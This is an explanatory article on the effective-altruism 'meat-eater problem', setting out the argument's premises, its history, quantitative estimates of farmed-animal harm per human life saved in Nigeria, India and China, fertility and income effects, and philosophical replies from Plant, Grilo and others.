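# The meat-eater problem: does saving human lives increase animal suffering?

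## The argument and where it came from

The meat-eater problem is the concern that helping people increases their consumption of animal products, and so the suffering of farmed animals. Some writers call it the "meat-eating problem" or the "poor meat-eater problem". In a typical case, a donor pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and a child who would have died of malaria survives. She grows up and eats chicken and farmed fish for several decades, in small amounts if she stays poor and in larger amounts if her country grows richer. Farms raise more animals to meet the demand. If those animals suffer enough, the donation that saved her may have done more harm than good.

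Most of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. This includes cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health and animal welfare, to decide which to focus on. Such comparisons usually treat the areas as separate, but the meat-eater problem connects them because progress in global health may make animal welfare worse.

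The usual example is GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar and recommends the best to donors. It has directed over $1 billion to fighting malaria, more than to any other cause. GiveWell estimates that this money will avert more than 200,000 deaths, mostly of young children, which is roughly $5,000 per death averted. The recipients include the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies nets, and Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive drugs in the malaria season.

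Factory farms raise animals in large numbers and close confinement to keep costs down. The philosopher Will MacAskill writes in *Effective Reducetarianism* that these farms produce the vast majority of the animals people eat, and inflict severe suffering to make food slightly cheaper. But he was writing for readers in rich countries. A child in rural Malawi may eat hens from a neighbour's yard, so her diet may not have the same effects.

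A net-negative life contains more bad than good for the one who lives it. The idea matters here because demand for meat affects how many animals exist, as well as how they live. As Sittler explains in *How should vegetarians actually live?*, farmers breed fewer animals when vegetarians buy less meat. This helps animals only if the ones not bred would have had lives so bad that it is better for them not to exist. Someone who thought those lives unpleasant but still worth having would do better to buy free-range beef or support humane slaughter.

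A flow-through effect is an indirect or later consequence of an action, beyond the benefit the donor intended. The extra chickens are a flow-through effect of the nets.

### The six premises

The full argument needs six premises. A reader can accept several of them and stop at the next.

1. The help adds years of human life, or income.
2. The added years or income add farmed animals.
3. Those animals have net-negative lives.
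4. The harm to them, properly weighed, exceeds the benefit to the people helped.
5. We should not, or need not, do what does more harm than good.
6. No other effect reverses the sum.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about demography and economics, and both can be partly true. For example, when a household starts buying chicken, the price rises a little and other buyers cut back, so farms increase production by somewhat less than the household eats.

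If premise 3 is false, more meat would mean more animals with lives worth living, so saving a child would also do good through its effect on animals. The economist Jayson Lusk (2016), in *Effective Altruism and the Meat Eater Problem*, makes this argument about beef cattle, most of which he thinks have fairly good lives in the United States. The argument is harder to make for other farmed animals. By his figures, one steer yields 500 to 600 pounds of meat. A chicken yields a few pounds, so a diet of chicken and fish involves far more animals, and hens in cages live in much worse conditions than cattle on grass.

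Premise 4 compares human benefit and animal suffering on one scale. Let B be the value of a year of life to the person who lives it, and S the suffering that her diet causes farmed animals in that year, in the same units. The harm ratio is S divided by B, and premise 4 is true of a saved life when the ratio is above 1. The ratio depends heavily on how one converts animal suffering into human units. A person who gives animals no weight sets S at zero and so rejects premise 4.

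Premise 5 moves the argument from the value of outcomes to what a donor may or must do. Its "should not" wording forbids the donation, while "need not" only removes the duty to make it. Michael Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, starts from the tension the argument creates for people who believe both that we must save strangers when we easily can and that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

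Premise 6 covers all the effects that the first four premises leave out, including those on wild animals, economic growth and the attitudes of later generations. If O is the sum of these effects for each year of life saved, the total is B − S + O. Premise 6 is false if O is large enough to make this total positive even though S exceeds B. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate O well enough to know whether the total is positive or negative, a problem they call cluelessness.

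### Lives saved and income raised

*Meat-eating problem*, a topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, defines the problem to include two ways that helping people can harm animals, by increasing the population and by raising real incomes. These are separate versions of the argument, and the evidence for each is different.

In the version about lives saved, a charity increases the number of people who eat animals. The effect depends on the number of extra years of human life multiplied by what a person eats in each. A child saved by a bed net at the age of two will do most of her eating decades later, so present diets are an uncertain guide. The number of extra years may also differ from her remaining lifespan, because parents who lose fewer children may choose to have fewer, and the population would then grow by less than the count of survivors suggests. If births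 fell by one for every death averted, the programme would add few human years overall and this version of the argument would be much weaker.

In the version about raising incomes, the same people buy more meat. Economists measure this response with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when their income rises by one per cent. Lusk cites a review that puts it at about 0.8 for meat and dairy in low-income countries. From this he calculates that if income per head in sub-Saharan Africa doubled, beef consumption would rise from 6.8 to 12.3 pounds per person a year, and 973 million people would need about 9.65 million more cows, or one for every hundred people. His 80 per cent increase is slightly too high because an elasticity describes small changes, and a constant elasticity of 0.8 gives a 74 per cent increase when income doubles (2 to the power 0.8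 is about 1.74). A more serious limitation is that he counts only cattle. Kyle Bogosian estimated in 2015 that each additional $1,000 a year for a relatively poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering. The EA Forum page reports this estimate with a warning not to take it literally. The range is too wide to settle premise 4 for the income version.

The harm ratio defined above does not settle the income version either, because it compares a whole year's diet with the value of a whole year of life. For a cash transfer, the comparison is between the extra meat and the extra wellbeing that the money buys, and both may shrink as a household gets richer. Declining to raise a family's income is also morally easier to defend than letting a child die, so premise 5 meets less resistance in this version.

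Vasco Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, recommends that funders who want to avoid the harm favour programmes that mostly reduce illness rather than deaths, such as those in mental health. These programmes improve people's lives without lengthening them much, so they avoid the first version of the argument. But people who recover from depression may also earn more, and then the second version applies.

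### Three conclusions

People who discuss the problem draw conclusions of very different strength from it.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Human charities are worth somewhat less than thought | 1, 2 and 3, with some weight for animals and a weak form of 6 |
| Some human charities do net harm | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
| One should stop funding them | All six, with 5 in its "should not" form |

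The first conclusion does not require premise 4. A harm ratio of 0.1 would be enough, since it would reduce the value of a saved year by a tenth. The weak form of premise 6 is that other neglected effects do not make up for this loss. If an estimate of a charity's value omits some farm suffering but also a larger long-run benefit, the charity is worth more than the estimate.

The second conclusion is about the total effects of particular charities in particular places. People in different countries eat different amounts of different animals, so it could be true of a programme in one country and false of the same programme in another. Because it is not a claim about what anyone should do, a person could accept it and still believe in a duty to rescue a dying child, whatever the child will later eat.

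The argument needs premise 5 to reach the third conclusion, and the weaker form of that premise only permits donors to stop giving. Donors can also accept the second conclusion and keep giving. Grilo notes that GiveWell could offset the near-term harm by funding the best animal-welfare work alongside its grants.

Two other arguments lead to the same advice and are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that animal charities do more good per dollar than human ones, as a donor may think. This is ordinary cause prioritization, and it would hold even if every child saved from malaria grew up vegan. The second is about complicity. In *How do you deal with the "meat eater" problem*, sammyboiz (2024) suggests that if eating meat is an atrocity, it seems wrong to save someone who will very likely go on to commit it, even apart from utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total wellbeing).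 This argument does not need premise 4, because it does not depend on whether the harm exceeds the benefit.

### History

According to the EA Forum page, the argument was first stated explicitly on 26 October 2009, when Jesper Östman (2009) posted *The poor meat eater problem* on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. His post included both versions of the argument. Östman argued that charities that improve the health and wealth of poor people may increase the demand for meat and so promote factory farming, which causes animals more suffering than pleasure. The discussion also covered population control and ways of helping people that would not raise meat consumption.

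In 2013 effective altruists began to argue more generally about indirect effects, and they mostly argued that these effects were good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *Flow-through effects* (2013) that economic development and human empowerment are likely to bring further improvements, many of them unforeseen. People protected by a bed net become better able to help others, who help others in turn, and he thought these indirect benefits could conceivably be much larger than the direct ones. His evidence was the long rise in incomes, health, education and civil rights. He considered possible harms from development, including pollution, climate change and nuclear war, but did not mention meat or farmed animals.

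In a comment on the same essay, Nick Beckstead, then a researcher in Oxford, proposed that donors consider a "flow-through ratio", the indirect good an action does for each unit of direct good. Karnofsky argued that this ratio is positive and perhaps large. A life-saving charity does net harm only if its ratio is below −1.

On 30 July of that year, Carl Shulman (2013) argued in *Vegan advocacy and pessimism about wild animal welfare* that meat production seems to reduce wild animal populations substantially because it takes land. Some of the animal advocates he addressed believed that wild animals' lives are so bad, and so numerous, that their suffering dwarfs anything on farms. If so, Shulman pointed out, poverty relief that raises meat consumption would on balance improve animal welfare in its direct effects. If wild animals' lives are good, their loss is a further harm of eating meat.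 He remained agnostic about which is true, so his post challenged premise 6 without taking a side on whether saving lives is harmful. The problem already had its name by then. Arepo (2013) opened a thread on Felicifia, *Shulman's Vegan advocacy & pessimism re wild animal welfare*, and Peter Hurford replied within days that the post's interaction with "the Poor Meat Eater problem" was very interesting.

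Three weeks after the post, Karnofsky, Shulman, Beckstead and two others discussed cause selection by telephone. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), one participant urged GiveWell to spend less effort refining its estimates of deaths averted per dollar and more studying what lower infant mortality does to a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but doubted that research would make much progress on them. He named factory farming, scientific research and bed nets as causes that interested him, and said he had trouble imagining a comparison that would convince him one of them was best.

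Scott Weathers posted *The meat eater problem* (Weathers, 2016) on the EA Forum on 29 February 2016. He wrote that anyone who calls life-saving work bad must first show that people in the countries concerned will eat a high share of factory-farmed meat over several generations, that this is bad for the animals on balance, and that the harm outweighs the lives saved. He had doubts about each claim. Some farming systems may give animals lives worth living, and bed nets may lower birth rates in the long run. He also estimated a chance of 10 to 20 per cent or more that meat alternatives or welfare campaigns would change what people in developing countries eat. He advised effective altruists to give more to animal organisations and to the development of meat alternatives, which readers could do without accepting that any health charity does harm. He also wrote to Lusk, whose reply, including calculations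 about cattle, appeared the following month.

Plant's paper brought the argument into a philosophy journal in 2022. In December 2024 Grilo applied it to two funders, GiveWell and the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, and gave estimates for China, India and Nigeria.

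## How much farmed-animal suffering one more person causes

Testing premises 1 to 4 means estimating the harm ratio, which requires measuring animal suffering and human benefit in the same unit. Health economists measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and averting one counts as one unit of benefit.

The welfare range brings animals into the same unit. It is the gap between the best and the worst an animal can feel per unit of time, as a fraction of the human gap. If a chicken's welfare range is 0.33, a very bad hour for a chicken counts a third as much as an equally extreme hour for a person. The harm ratio is then a sum over species:

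harm ratio = sum of (animals alive per person × suffering per animal-year × welfare range) ÷ value of a human year

Counting the animals alive at any moment, instead of the number killed, accounts for lifespan. A meat chicken lives about seven weeks, so seven or eight in succession make one chicken-year. Governments publish figures on animal numbers, but the suffering and the welfare range are matters of judgement, and most of the disagreement comes from them.

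### Plant's chicken-years

Plant simplifies by counting only chickens, which make up over 80 per cent of the life-years of land animals raised for food. He uses an estimate by Matheny and Chan that about 9 billion chickens are born each year in the United States and live a total of 1.44 billion chicken-years. That is about five chicken-years for every year an American lives. Saving an average American meat eater therefore does more harm than good, other things being equal, unless people are more than five times as happy as chickens are unhappy.

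Plant thinks a reasonable person could put the two at about the same level, which gives a harm ratio of 5. He writes that most of his own waking hours feel only mildly good, while farmers keep meat chickens at about a square foot per bird and 90 per cent of the birds cannot walk properly by the end of their lives. He also quotes the veterinary scientist John Webster, who said that these birds are in chronic pain for the last fifth of their lives. Plant's comparison depends on how people and chickens feel on average, even if people are capable of much greater happiness. Other goods in human lives, such as friendship and knowledge, would have to be worth four times as much to an average person as her happiness to bring the ratio down to 1.

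Comparing one's own mood with footage of a chicken shed is weak evidence, and Plant accepts that others will reach a different number. His figure of five chicken-years is also based on the United States. Nigeria has only 1.12 living poultry birds per person, so people there would need to be 12 per cent happier than the birds are unhappy to offset the birds' suffering. Plant thinks his thesis is far less plausible in poorer parts of the world.

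### Nigeria, India, China and the world

In *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, Grilo adds fish and shrimp and gives a value for every term of the ratio for 2022. He measures suffering by comparing a year of an animal's life on a farm with a year of its happiest possible life. For a meat chicken in conventional conditions, he estimates that the farm year is 2.27 times as bad as the happiest year would be good. His welfare ranges are median estimates from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares animals' capacities for feeling. Multiplying 2.27 by a chicken's range of about 0.33 gives 0.754 DALYs per bird per year.

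In Nigeria, the 1.12 birds alive per person account for 0.841 DALYs a year. The 1.08 farmed fish per person (including other aquatic animals except shrimp) add 0.178, at 0.165 each, and the 4.08 farmed shrimp per person add 1.08, at 0.265 each. The total is 2.10 DALYs. Grilo values the human year at 0.908, which is one year minus the average health lost to disability, so the animal total is 2.31 times the value of the human year.

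Four shrimp account for just over half of the harm estimated for Nigeria. Grilo assumes that 95 per cent of shrimp suffocate in air and 5 per cent die in ice slurry. His post lists their suffering as 7.13, on the scale where a chicken's is 2.27, but his weights give 8.55, which matches his table.

The last two rows below use lower welfare ranges that Grilo adopted in August 2025. He has not published these ratios; they come from putting the new ranges into his 2024 table.

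| DALYs per person per year | World | China | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to poultry | 2.66 | 3.26 | 0.467 | 0.841 |
| Harm to farmed fish | 2.30 | 7.64 | 1.03 | 0.178 |
| Harm to farmed shrimp | 8.73 | 19.9 | 3.05 | 1.08 |
| Value of a human year | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.879 | 0.908 |
| **Harm ratio, December 2024** | **15.5** | **34.6** | **5.17** | **2.31** |
| Ratio with shrimp at zero | 5.61 | 12.3 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
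| Ratio with 2025 ranges, fish unchanged | 3.4 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| Ratio with 2025 ranges, fish cut as much as chickens | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Very little is known about what shrimp feel, if they feel anything. Rethink Priorities' estimates of their welfare range run from 0 at the 5th percentile to 1.15 at the 95th, which would mean shrimp can have stronger feelings than people. Between those two estimates, the Nigerian ratio rises from 1.12 to 45.3 and the Chinese ratio from 12.3 to 841. Grilo takes the upper ends seriously because they mean that saving lives could be hugely harmful. In 2024 he also thought the medians were probably too low, because they were calculated as if animals lacked every capacity that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out.

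Eight months later he had switched to a method that gives much lower ranges. It divides an animal's neuron count by the human count and raises the result to a power. With his preferred power of 0.5, the chicken's range falls to 0.05, or 15.3 per cent of the earlier figure, and the shrimp's falls to 0.001, or 3.23 per cent. Nigeria's ratio then drops to 0.38 even if the fish keep their old range, and it would be lower still if theirs fell too.

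The estimate depends heavily on the power chosen. At 0.188, which best fits Rethink Priorities' more recent estimates, a chicken's range is again about a third of a person's. At 1, where feeling is proportional to the number of neurons, it is about one four-hundredth. Adam Shriver, in a report for Rethink Priorities, found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Lusk would instead consider the ability to contemplate pain, find meaning in it and dread more of it, and he concludes that it takes much more to produce a unit of suffering in a cow than in a person.

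So premise 4 looks fairly secure for China, where the ratio stays above 1 in every row of the table, and very insecure for Nigeria. These numbers also depend on the moral assumption that a unit of welfare counts the same in any species.

### What the people helped actually eat

A national average includes people who can afford chicken every week, and the families who receive bed nets are mostly poorer than those people. Grilo grants that these families cause less harm to animals than the average person. But he notes that, across countries, meat consumption and life satisfaction both rise roughly with the logarithm of income. If poorer people eat fewer animals and are also less satisfied with their lives, their ratio of meat consumption to life satisfaction could be higher or lower than the average person's.

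This reply is weak. Two quantities can rise together without staying in proportion, and a very poor family's consumption of farmed animals can fall close to zero while their lives remain well worth living. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Grilo's own table, where the value of a human year is based on disability and is highest in Nigeria, the poorest of the three countries. By the table's figures, a Nigerian whose consumption of farmed animals is less than 43 per cent of the national average has a ratio below 1.

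One commenter on the post questioned the shrimp figure for India, which exports up to 95 per cent of the shrimp it farms. He suspected that most people helped by GiveWell's grants there had never seen a shrimp. Grilo answered that his figure of 371 grams per person already allows for trade, but the commenter had found a figure nearer 100 grams. India's ratio is still 1.70 without any shrimp, so the dispute matters less than it seems to.

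The way poor people's animals live may matter more than the number they eat. Another commenter suggested that large-scale farms do not reach the remote areas where many beneficiaries live. Grilo replied that health programmes have trouble reaching those places too. He may be right, but his table applies the suffering of a meat chicken in a conventional shed to every bird, including backyard hens, and to fish. If half of Nigeria's birds have lives that are neutral overall, the ratio falls from 2.31 to 1.85. If shrimp suffering is also set to zero, it falls to 0.66.

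Village farming may not last for the lifetime of a child saved today. As countries grow richer, they generally eat more meat and their farms industrialise, according to *Meat consumption and production in developing countries*, published by the research group Animal Ask in 2023. There are many exceptions. Some countries have grown richer without eating much more meat, and some farm far less intensively than others at the same level of wealth.

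### Prices

Plant argues that each chicken bought adds one chicken on average, even though farms and shops deal in bulk. If farmers order chickens in batches of 50, then 49 purchases out of 50 change nothing and one leads to 50 more birds, but nobody knows which purchase that will be. The example is a reply to some philosophers who argue that, because of bulk dealing, a single shopper makes no difference to how many animals farms raise.

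Higher prices still reduce the effect, because other buyers cut back. In a 2019 spreadsheet, Bogosian assumed that buying an extra kilogram of beef leads farms to produce 0.68 kilograms more. The reduction for chicken is probably smaller. The OECD's *Meat* (2026), which projects meat markets to 2035, describes poultry as the meat whose supply responds fastest to demand, because the birds grow quickly and the farms need less land and money to start.

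Grilo dismisses the price objection because the harm would have to fall to 43.3 per cent of his estimate for Nigeria to break even, and to 2.89 per cent for China. He is right on his headline figures, since even Bogosian's reduction for beef would only lower Nigeria's ratio of harm to benefit from 2.31 to about 1.6, and break-even is 1. But with shrimp set to zero, Nigeria's ratio starts at 1.12, and any reduction of more than 11 per cent would bring it below 1. Several objections that are each too weak to overturn the 2.31 result would therefore overturn this one in combination, or even alone.

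### Whether the animals' lives are bad

Everything so far assumes premise 3, that farmed animals have net-negative lives. Weathers doubted this for some farmed animals. He drew on welfare ratings by the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, who scores caged laying hens at −8 but chickens raised for meat at +3, meaning that their lives are worth living. The parent birds that breed those chickens score −4, but there is only one for every 144 offspring. On Norwood's ratings, eating chicken meat therefore increases animal welfare, while eating eggs from caged hens reduces it.

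Weathers thought that most chickens at the time probably had very bad lives, and he hoped the move to cage-free farming would help. Norwood's score for meat chickens is hard to reconcile with the lameness and chronic pain that Plant describes, unless the earlier weeks of the bird's life are good enough to outweigh the last ones. Whether the bird's life is good overall depends mainly on how much an hour of severe pain weighs against an hour of mild comfort, which no experiment has settled. Someone who weighs them as Norwood does should reverse the sign of the poultry figure and count it as a benefit of saving lives. Even Grilo, who gives chickens a very low score now, expects their lives to become positive within a few decades in some countries.

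### Cultivated meat

Meat grown from animal cells, without a living animal, would end most of this suffering if people switched to it, so the harm ratio depends on how soon they switch. Plant imagines Tim, who is 30 and has 40 more years to live. Tim's diet causes five chicken-years of suffering a year. If people are as happy as chickens are unhappy, eight years of that diet cancel out the happiness of all 40 years he has left. On that assumption, saving him is worthwhile only if the switch comes in less than eight years. Plant began thinking about the problem in 2017 and by late 2022 saw no sign that the switch had come any closer.

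The limit is the person's remaining years divided by the harm ratio, so a low ratio makes it much longer. Plant gives a limit of 16 years for a child of ten, but on the assumptions he uses for Tim, who will die at 70, the child has 60 years left and the limit is 12. For a Nigerian child with 60 years left, the limit would be 26 years at a ratio of 2.31 and almost 54 at a ratio of 1.12. The true limits are somewhat longer because small children eat less than adults.

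Twelve years looks too short for the switch, since the OECD expects the world to eat 12 per cent more meat, and 20 per cent more poultry, in 2035 than in 2023–2025. Nobody can rule out the switch over fifty years, so the objection has some force in countries where the ratio is already close to 1.

### Fewer births

The number of people a charity adds also depends on how far births fall when fewer children die. *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman 2014), which GiveWell commissioned, reviews the evidence. The raw trends suggest a huge effect. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7 and child deaths per woman fell from 1.8 to 0.21, so births fell by about two for each death averted. A comparison across countries in 1990 gives a ratio of four to one.

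Roodman is skeptical of these figures. It is hard to believe that a family would have four more children because it had lost one. Schooling and rising incomes reduce both births and deaths, and women who have fewer children also have fewer who can die. After weighing historical records, cross-country comparisons, natural experiments and large household surveys, he concludes that the fall in births varies by place and is rarely more than one per life saved.

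Where couples aim for a particular family size, and the average has been falling towards two children or fewer, he expects nearly one fewer birth for each child saved. Where couples do little to limit births, as in Niger and Mali, he finds a reduction of one half or one third of a birth more plausible. The link there is mostly biological. Breastfeeding delays the return of fertility, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner. Better health can also raise births, because a woman without malaria is more likely to carry a pregnancy to term.

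Whether fewer births shrink the meat-eater problem depends on how one counts the people who are never born. Suppose that each life saved prevents half a birth, and that the unborn person would have lived and eaten like the child who was saved. The extra animal suffering then falls by half. If only the saved child's life counts as a benefit, the harm ratio also falls by half, and Nigeria's 2.31 becomes about 1.16. If the prevented half a birth counts as a loss, the human benefit falls by half too, and the ratio stays at 2.31. If each life saved prevents one birth, this second way of counting leaves almost no benefit and almost no harm.

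Timing complicates this slightly. Grilo points out that saving a child makes the population one person larger immediately, whereas any birth averted by her survival would have happened later. Her extra eating therefore begins before any reduction from the averted birth.

### Rising incomes

Bogosian's *Quantifying the Impact of Economic Growth on Meat Consumption* (2015) gives the best-known estimate for the income version of the argument. He started with York and Gossard's finding that people in African countries eat 1.66 kilograms more meat a year for every extra $1,000 of income per head, adjusted for local prices. He divided this increase among types of meat using United Nations data, then applied the writer Brian Tomasik's estimates of the suffering caused by producing each kilogram.

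An extra $1,000 a year was estimated to cause 0.65 to 138 days of suffering for chickens and rabbits, 0.16 to 41 for pigs, goats and sheep, and 0.04 to 13 for larger animals. These add up to the 1 to 190 days that the EA Forum page reports. His middle estimates were about 10 days, 2 days and 1 day, respectively. The ranges are wide partly because he allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. Tomasik's figures describe American farms, while African animals are smaller, so each kilogram takes more of them, and some live in less intensive conditions.

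Bogosian had left out fish because he believed Africans did not eat more of it as they grew richer. In *kbog did an oopsie! (new meat eater problem numbers)*, a 2019 post under his username, he explained that he had misread York and Gossard. Fish consumption rises by 0.79 kilograms per $1,000, and he supposed 0.6 of this comes from farms. With fish included and new welfare estimates, the harm to animals equalled lowering one person's welfare by 2 points for a year on a scale from −100 to +100. Setting wild animals aside, he called himself agnostic about whether growth does good on balance, except when it lifts people out of serious poverty, where a little money improves life most. He had also stressed in 2015 that he was measuring economic growth, and that a charity may improve people's lives much more than it raises their incomes.

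The harm is much larger on Grilo's figures. If Nigerians' incomes doubled and they ate 74 per cent more poultry, fish and shrimp, as Lusk's elasticity implies, the harm would grow by 1.55 DALYs per person per year. A doubled income can hardly be worth more than a year of healthy life. With the 2025 welfare ranges and fish unchanged, the extra harm is only 0.25 DALYs, and a poor family might well gain more than that. So the income version of the problem is as sensitive to welfare ranges as the version about lives saved.

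Current projections suggest that rising incomes will not change African diets much in the near future. The OECD expects total meat consumption in Africa to rise by about 32 per cent by 2035, mainly because of population growth, with only limited increases in consumption per person. According to the OECD's *Agricultural and food markets*, the population of sub-Saharan Africa will grow by 2.2 per cent a year, or about a quarter over ten years. But a child saved this year will still be under ten in 2035, so these projections do not cover the decades in which she will eat most of her food.

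## Moral replies and the public disputes over them

The argument needs premise 5 to get from a harm ratio above 1 to the conclusion that we may let a child die. Plant relies on the weaker form of that premise, that we need not do what does more harm than good. He writes for people who already think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because the animals suffer, and he takes no position on whether they are right.

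### Plant's argument

Plant begins with a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued for decades both for life-saving charity and against factory farming. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can easily pull her out, but doing so will ruin his expensive suit. Almost everyone thinks he must save her. Plant calls the principle behind this judgment the Duty of Easy Rescue. It requires us to save a stranger's life in a one-off case where we physically can and the sacrifice is trivial. He excludes repeated rescues because people are less sure that we must save hundreds of strangers when each rescue requires a sacrifice.

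In Plant's next case, the drowning person is a dictator who will go on to torture and terrorise thousands of people. Plant thinks we may let him drown, because his death is the lesser evil. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, hold that we must choose the lesser evil, and their opponents hold that we at least may.

The comparison may look unfair because the dictator deserves his fate and a child does not. In a footnote, Plant imagines a dictator who does the same things only because a drug or a spell controls him. Plant thinks it might still be permissible to let this innocent man drown to prevent the harm, even if it would be wrong to kill him. Plant therefore does not need to show that meat eaters are guilty of anything, and he doubts that they are, since they do what everyone around them does.

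Three claims now conflict:

1. We have a Duty of Easy Rescue.
2. Meat eaters' diets cause so much animal suffering that leaving a stranger to die is, in expectation, the lesser evil. Plant calls this the Strong Anti-Carnism Thesis.
3. Nobody has to bring about the greater evil.

Plant treats the third claim as beyond dispute, so anyone who accepts the thesis has to give up the duty. He argues that giving it up is less of a loss than it seems, because the duty follows from the beliefs that saving a life does a great deal of good overall and that we must do good when it is easy. If the first belief is false, the duty no longer follows. Under his revised duty, we need not save strangers unless we are confident that they do not eat meat.

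Many people would reject this account of the duty and say that the passer-by owes the rescue to the child herself, whatever it does to total welfare. They can still accept letting the dictator drown, because saving him would do overwhelming harm to thousands of people. But they may think a child keeps her claim to help until the harm is far beyond break-even, and a ratio of 2 or even 5 might not be enough to override it. Plant's cases do not rule this out, because the dictator's crimes are much worse than one person's diet.

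Plant says that he cannot show the thesis to be true, only that people who object to factory farming should not dismiss it, and that some of them will accept it. He denies that the thesis justifies killing meat eaters. Non-consequentialists usually allow killing only to prevent a much greater harm, and a consequentialist could do more for animals by staying out of prison and campaigning. Plant concludes that effects on animals reduce the value of aid to poor countries but do not necessarily make it harmful, because people there eat much less meat. If Singer, as a consequentialist, accepted the thesis, he would have to say that saving the child is wrong.

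Grilo replied to the paper on the EA Forum in 2023, in a post also titled *The Meat Eater Problem*. He agreed that the thesis is surprisingly plausible for people who object to meat because of animal suffering, but doubted the revised duty because he was unsure whether eating fewer animals is good in the long run. He also pointed out that, unlike chickens, people can act on moral reasons, so a person who is bad for animals now may later help them.

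### The value of a human life

One objection is that perhaps nobody can measure a person's happiness against a chicken's misery. Plant answers that people who call meat-eating wrong have already compared the animal's suffering with the pleasure of eating it. But their comparison is much easier. Weeks of pain so clearly outweigh a few good meals that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the verdict, whereas Plant's thesis fails if his estimate is wrong by a factor of five. He also argues that if two options are incomparable in value, we may choose either, so the passer-by may still walk on. That follows only for someone who bases the duty to rescue on a comparison of value.

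A more promising objection is that human lives contain goods besides happiness. For it to succeed on Plant's American numbers, these goods would have to be worth four times as much as the happiness. Plant tests this by comparing two losses. In the first, four people's happiness drops to a neutral level. In the second, one person's knowledge, friendship, autonomy and health drop to neutral. If the other goods are worth more than four times as much as happiness, the first loss is smaller, which Plant does not find obvious.

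Plant's view that most waking hours feel only mildly good counts against him here, because four people who drop from mildly good to neutral lose fairly little. Many would accept that loss to save one person from losing her friends, her freedom and her health. Plant also adds the goods together, though he concedes in a note that they may combine differently. Friendship and knowledge might count only once a person is happy enough, and then make up most of the value of her life. The objection is even stronger in poor countries. Nigeria has 1.12 birds per person, so if people are as happy as the birds are unhappy, the other goods would need to be worth only 12 per cent as much as the happiness.

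One can also say that a chicken's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person, because a chicken has a lower moral status. This discount comes on top of the welfare range. With five chicken-years for each human year, the discount has to be at least 80 per cent to bring the harm ratio down to 1. Plant knows of no living philosopher who defends one that large. Shelly Kagan, who argues that animals with greater psychological capacities may have higher status, suggested in lectures that any discount would be very small. The discount needed varies by country, from 11 per cent for Nigeria (counting only birds, as Plant does) to 97 per cent for China on Grilo's 2024 figures.

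Plant's better argument against a steep discount is that if status depends on reasoning ability, the pain of young children and of people with severe cognitive disabilities would also count for much less, which almost nobody accepts. Basing status on species avoids this result but requires explaining why species matters so much. Anyone who can explain that escapes Plant's inconsistency, because a chicken's suffering could make eating it wrong even at a fifth of its full weight.

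### Other people's choices and small harms

The passer-by does not hurt any chickens, though the child may later choose to. Some philosophers give less weight to effects that come about through someone else's actions. Frances Kamm discusses a drug that could save either five people or one surgeon, who would then save a hundred others. She thinks the hundred should count, but at less than full weight. Plant supposes that this means discounting the harm by about 10 per cent, which makes no difference unless harm and benefit are nearly equal. By his method they are nearly equal in Nigeria, where the discount would lower the ratio of harm to benefit from 1.12 to 1.01. But Kamm gives no percentage, and her example is about benefits. Someone might apply a much larger discount to harms that another adult freely chooses to cause.

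One commenter on Grilo's 2024 post thought it unfair to hold against a child something she has not yet done. He compared it to turning away an immigrant because people from the same country commit crimes at a certain rate. The case for animals had persuaded him to change his own diet, and he thought a rescued child might do the same. Grilo replied that people's choices usually resemble those of others in similar conditions, so one should not assume that she will. Grilo's reply is fair as a prediction. The objection about injustice would succeed if the argument treated her death as a punishment, but Plant's case of the drugged dictator was meant to show that the argument does not require guilt. The remaining question is how far a statistical forecast can weaken a person's claim to be helped, and most people would say very little.

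Others hold that many small harms can never add up to one very large one, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Plant replies that a chicken's life is much worse than a headache. A bird that lives for seven weeks and is awake for 16 hours a day is conscious for over 750 hours, and an average hour in a factory farm is probably at least as bad as an hour of headache. Each bird therefore suffers the equivalent of several hundred headaches.

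This defeats the version of the view that ignores only trivial harms. A stricter version compares what each individual stands to lose, and a ten-year-old who drowns loses perhaps 60 years of life. Someone who thinks that only losses of a similar size count against hers could accept everything Plant writes about chickens and still save her. The drawback of this position is that no amount of animal suffering could ever count against saving one person.

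### Rescuing and then offsetting

The passer-by could also save the child and then make up for the harm. He might ask her to stop eating meat, although Plant expects most people to think this request mad. If one in ten people agreed when asked, the expected harm would fall by 10 per cent. Offsetting the harm by paying an animal charity to produce a benefit of equal size looks more practical.

Grilo estimates that offsetting the harm would be very cheap. On his figures, cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, avert 4.59 DALYs per dollar, and similar campaigns for meat chickens avert 1.67. The average person in the world causes 13.7 DALYs of harm a year, which would cost $2.98 to offset through cage-free campaigns or $8.20 through the meat-chicken campaigns. For a Nigerian, who causes 2.10 DALYs a year, it would cost about 46 cents or $1.26. Offsetting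 60 years of a Nigerian's harm would therefore cost between $27 and $75, or about 1 per cent of the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell's grants spend to avert a death.

These prices depend on Grilo's estimates of what campaigns achieve, but they depend less on welfare ranges than the harm ratio does. If chickens feel less than he assumed, eating them does less harm and helping them does less good in the same proportion, so the price of offsetting that part of the harm stays the same.

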